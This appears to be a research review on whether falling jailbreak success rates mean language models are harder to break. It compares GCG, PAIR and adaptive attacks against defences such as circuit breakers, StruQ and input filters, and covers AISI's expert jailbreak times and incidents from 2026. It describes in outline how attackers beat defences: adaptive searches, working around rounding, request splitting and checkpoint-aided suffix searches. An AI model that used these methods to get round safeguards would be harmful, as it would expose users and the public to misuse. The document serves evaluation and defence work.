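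OpenAI also chose the requests, ran the tests and graded its own model. A developer can test its model without the outer filters, which outsiders usually can't do, but it has a commercial interest in the result. The tests cover only cybersecurity, and the published rates do not separate automated searches from other jailbreaks. The rates are therefore better evidence about Astra's refusals in general than about prompt optimisation.

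Anthropic also tested its own Constitutional Classifiers, but it compared a model with and without these filters, not an older model with a newer one.

### Newer models that do worse

A low success rate can quickly rise again. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, attacks using a single persuasive message succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5. An automated search did about as well as those attacks on Fable 5.1. Both models' rates are still low compared with those for Gemini 2.5, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

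Some newer OpenAI models were also easier to jailbreak than earlier ones. In Huang and colleagues' transfer tests, AutoDAN's prompts worked four times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-4, and the team also reported a higher success rate on o3-mini than on the earlier o1-preview. Ordinary GCG stayed at or near zero on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so testing only GCG would not have revealed the change.

Wu and colleagues found that the result depended on the attack even when everything else was the same. Their filter, Llama 3 70B, checked both the prompt and the reply. An attack counted as successful only if it passed the filter and GPT-4.1 rated the reply at least slightly helpful. The target models were the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

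| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes from Vicuna | 20% | 5% |
| PAIR | 23% | 31% |
| Handwritten template with random search | 15% | 20% |

With 100 requests, GCG's fall is larger than chance would usually produce, but the two rises are not. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna may work unusually well on GPT-3.5, so the fall may not reflect better safety training.

Downey-Webb and colleagues report much higher transfer for GCG on GPT-4. They optimised their suffixes on Llama 2, where the suffixes worked on 9.0% of requests, compared with 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4. The difference between the two OpenAI models is only three requests out of 200. Oddly, the suffixes did worst on Llama 2, and some successes may be requests that the OpenAI models would have answered without a suffix.

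The paper also reports GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 inconsistently, giving it as 0.5% in another table. The paper's judge agreed with human labels 71.9% of the time on average. On the two OpenAI models, it agreed much more often for GCG (90% and 100%) than for TAP (20% and 40%), so the TAP results are less reliable.

GPT-4 has more published results for ordinary GCG than any other commercial model. Zou and colleagues report success rates of 24–35% for single suffixes, Mazeika and colleagues 22%, Downey-Webb and colleagues 17%, *Guiding not Forcing* 6%, Wu and colleagues 5% and Huang and colleagues 0%. OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times, which may explain some of the differences. But the results would show a steep decline from 2023 to 2026 if plotted by publication date, even though every test used some version of GPT-4.

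## Do falling rates mean that the models are harder to break?

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resists almost every prompt, or that the search was too weak to find the prompts that work. The measured rate combines the two:

success rate = share of requests with a working prompt × chance that the search finds one

Suppose a tester attacks a model that refuses to give pancake recipes and succeeds on 5% of requests. Perhaps only 5% of the requests have a prompt that works, and the search found them all. Or perhaps every request has one but the search finds it only one time in twenty, in which case a better search could raise the rate to 100% without any change to the model.

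To tell these apart, the tester has to attack the same model again with a stronger search. If the rate rises, the first search was weak. If it doesn't, the model may be robust, or the second search may also have been too weak. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove that a defence is robust, only that strong attempts to break it have failed.

### The precedent from image recognition

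Researchers in image recognition learned this over about a decade. Nasr and colleagues recall that defences published at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. These variants worked because attackers had adapted them to each defence.

Some defences had stopped the standard attacks only by making the gradient useless, without removing the inputs that fool the model. For example, a classifier might look at the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1. Its score for "waffle" rises with brightness, and its answer changes from "pancake" to "waffle" at 0.5. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The defence rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. A tiny change, from 0.42 to 0.421, now leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who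 knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, raise the brightness to 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, and get "waffle".

Some defences for language models seem to affect GCG in a similar way. TrapSuffix deliberately makes the loss misleading. R2D2 made GCG's search stall but did much less to stop PAIR. In image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it used attacks optimised during the training itself, and it protected only against those kinds of attack. R2D2 uses this kind of training, and its results fit the pattern.

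Nasr and colleagues think researchers now test language model defences less well than they tested image defences ten years ago. Many reuse a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run GCG exactly as published. This is partly because no attack on text is as reliable and uses as little compute as the attacks on images. A low success rate is therefore also more likely to result from a weak search.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

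In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 defences. Most of these defences had been published with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team adapted the attacks it thought most likely to work and ran them with plenty of computation. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

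| Defence | What it does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 96% and 98%, with two attacks |
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted part of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Train the model to break off harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Same aim, with different training | 96% |
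| Protect AI; Prompt Guard; Model Armor | Filter the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The result for circuit breakers shows how much the success rate depends on the attack. Ordinary GCG had succeeded against this defence only about 2% of the time. The tests did not use identical requests and judges, but that could hardly explain a rise from 2% to 100%.

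Against MELON, a strong search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence's design, and knowing the design raised that to 95%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker scored poorly early in its training, found a few prompts that partly worked, and then improved suddenly, so a tester who had stopped early would have reported that the defence held.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for text unreliable and recommend searching over readable text instead. Their experiments provide little evidence either way, because they ran GCG against only one defence, RPO. It succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning (98%).

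They also ran a competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants solved every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively in all of them. The comparison shows that a crowd of motivated people, which is roughly what a public chatbot faces, finds attacks that one search misses. It doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search, because a challenge counted as broken if anyone solved it.

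False positives are unlikely to explain the high rates, because the team checked the successful attacks by hand. Its attackers did exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by repeating a string many times so that the model would echo it.

The results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks of commercial services:

- Ten of the 12 defences were tested on prompt injection. Only RPO and circuit breakers were tested on jailbreaks.
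- The attackers often had feedback that a commercial service can withhold. Against the filters, they saw the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Against RPO and circuit breakers, the reinforcement learning attack used the model's probabilities.
- Nearly all the defences were published research or downloadable filters. Google's Model Armor is a commercial product, but the team did not test it as one layer of a complete service with account monitoring.

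Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

### The same model with a better search

A stronger test of the weak-search explanation is to keep the model fixed and improve only the search. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* for StruQ and for SecAlign, an earlier version of MetaSecAlign. They compared standard GCG with a version that could also use checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. The attacker hid a harmless instruction to print "Hacked" in data that the model was reading, and the attack succeeded if the reply began with that word.

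Standard GCG, with a separate suffix for each prompt, succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts against a version of Llama 3 8B with SecAlign. Running it for as many steps as the stronger search barely changed that rate. Across three small open models, the stronger search had success rates of up to 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ. The next table gives more results for suffixes found on the Llama 3 model.

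| Test | Standard GCG | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Separate suffixes for 20 prompts with varied instructions | 15% | 80% |
| One universal suffix, tried on 198 new prompts | 0% | 75.3% |
| The same universal suffix, sent to Meta's own defended model | 0% | 63.9% |

The second row is the clearest example of a misleading zero. Both searches attacked the same weights, used the same basic algorithm and could take the same number of steps. A suffix that worked on three-quarters of new prompts existed, but standard GCG didn't find it. An attacker who tried that suffix on five independent prompts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The problem isn't limited to GCG, because BEAST, a different search method, went from 0% to 80% with the same help.

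Real attackers don't usually have a developer's checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only the published weights from before and after the defence was added. This attacker succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. The attack in the third row of the table needed no access to the target's weights. Transfer depended on the models being closely related, since suffixes found on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta's.

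The audit covered small open models defending against prompt injection, so it doesn't show that working GCG suffixes exist for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. It does show that a model can be very easy to break even when standard GCG has a success rate of zero against it. Only the developer of a closed model has the checkpoints needed to run the audit, and Yang and colleagues argue that developers should run it before release.

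### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of commercial systems in partnership with their developers. Its testers can use any method, so the failure of one algorithm affects their results much less. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks avoided the large loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues found with PAIR.

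The effort needed to jailbreak a model rose sharply in some cases. For one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse, using a technique that was already public. For a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to develop a new jailbreak.

In a talk that month, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave further figures from AISI's tests. He called time a "pretty rough metric".

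| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Other harmful topics and biological misuse, on one model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The other two rows make the 40-fold increase harder to interpret. AISI doesn't name the two models, and if they came from different developers, some of the increase could reflect that rather than six months of progress. The increase also applies only to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. On other topics, the testers often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some systems answered certain harmful questions without any jailbreak.

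Each time seems to come from a single successful search, so chance could also account for some of the gap. If an expert had the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, and the two models were equally hard to break, there would be about a 2% chance (1 in 43) that the newer one took at least 42 times as long. The newer model was therefore probably harder to break, but 40 times is a very uncertain estimate of how much harder.

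How long a model takes to break also depends on what attackers already know. The first model took 10 minutes to break partly because someone else had already found the technique. But Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defences improve. If the testers are getting better, a model that takes as long to break as last year's is better defended.

AISI attributes the gains to companies' work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. It compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This matches Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger open models were no harder to jailbreak. A developer's next model therefore won't necessarily be as well defended as its last.

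### Tests and responses in 2026

AISI planned to publish regular editions of its report, but its blog lists no second edition, so there is no updated series of times. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, gives some individual results second-hand. It reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, AISI found a universal jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent.

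CNAS presents these results as part of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. The times alone don't support this or show another large improvement in defences, because six hours is close to the seven hours AISI reported in 2025. The topics and testing conditions may also have differed.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Wei and colleagues report that splitting a request into several harmless-looking questions also still succeeds at high rates on commercial models.

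AISI's result is particularly important for prompt optimisation because it shows that an automated search can still work where older searches fail. But AISI lists several reasons why ordinary attackers would struggle to repeat it. The research took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The repeated flags would probably have got a normal account banned.

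AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both have since developed mitigations for it. AISI doubts that better filters alone will be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. It is still working with the companies to test their defences.

Developers are running large automated searches for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 graphics processor to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It plans to keep searching while the model is in use, and it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. OpenAI would be unlikely to search on this scale if it expected to find nothing. An outsider who reruns a published algorithm for a few hours is probably repeating, on a tiny scale, something the developer has already tried.

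### Cost, or a single success?

Success rates are a poor guide to how much an attack costs. If attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A PAIR search cost about three cents in Chao and colleagues' tests. At that price, a fall in the success rate from 50% to 0.5% would raise the average cost of a successful jailbreak from 6 cents to $6. The model would be a hundred times harder to break by this measure, but almost anyone could still afford to break it. Account bans could add far more to the cost than this fall would, but most academic tests leave them out.

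There is a good case for measuring security by the time and effort an attack takes. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no test would not distinguish a system that took 10 minutes to break from one that took seven hours. The effort required also affects who can attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. Even a temporary delay can be useful, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to exploit it. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards focus on making malicious use harder at scale.

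Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view, which is standard in computer security. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask only whether the defence holds. They accept that the amount of computation an attack needs can make a defence secure, but only if it is more than anyone can realistically obtain, as with good encryption. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

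The most serious objection to measuring the effort needed to find a jailbreak is that people can share it. If one expert spends seven hours finding a universal prompt and 1,000 people use it, the search averages about 25 seconds per user. The seven-hour figure shows how hard the prompt was to find the first time, but how much protection that difficulty gives afterwards depends on whether the prompt stays secret and, for a hosted model, how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak.

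A single success also matters more for some requests than for others. One answer might cause serious harm if it supplies the one fact an attacker was missing, whereas a long project requires a jailbreak that keeps working without getting the account banned. Cost therefore seems the better measure for comparing services and tracking them over time, as long as testers state who did the work, what those people already knew, and whether the figure covers finding the jailbreak or reusing it. A high average cost is much less reassuring for the few requests where one answer could be catastrophic.

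One reported jailbreak has already had large consequences. According to CNAS, within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak, not a universal one, and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration said the report came from a highly credible partner. Anthropic later restored access worldwide.

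Without an agreed measure of severity, neither side could easily show whether the response was proportionate. A jailbreak claim can also be much weaker than it sounds. In a case Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic, judging its own product, replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

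Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is meant to reflect both how difficult a jailbreak is to use and how much harm it could do. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on the jailbreak's breadth, how much capability the attacker gains, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. CNAS proposes a similar assessment that covers sharing more directly, by including how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

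Severity and success rates can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the outside red-team study found that model much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Both findings could be correct, because the study counted any reply that its judges considered harmful, however little it would help an attacker. How reassuring Anthropic's finding is also depends on how thoroughly the company searched for such jailbreaks.
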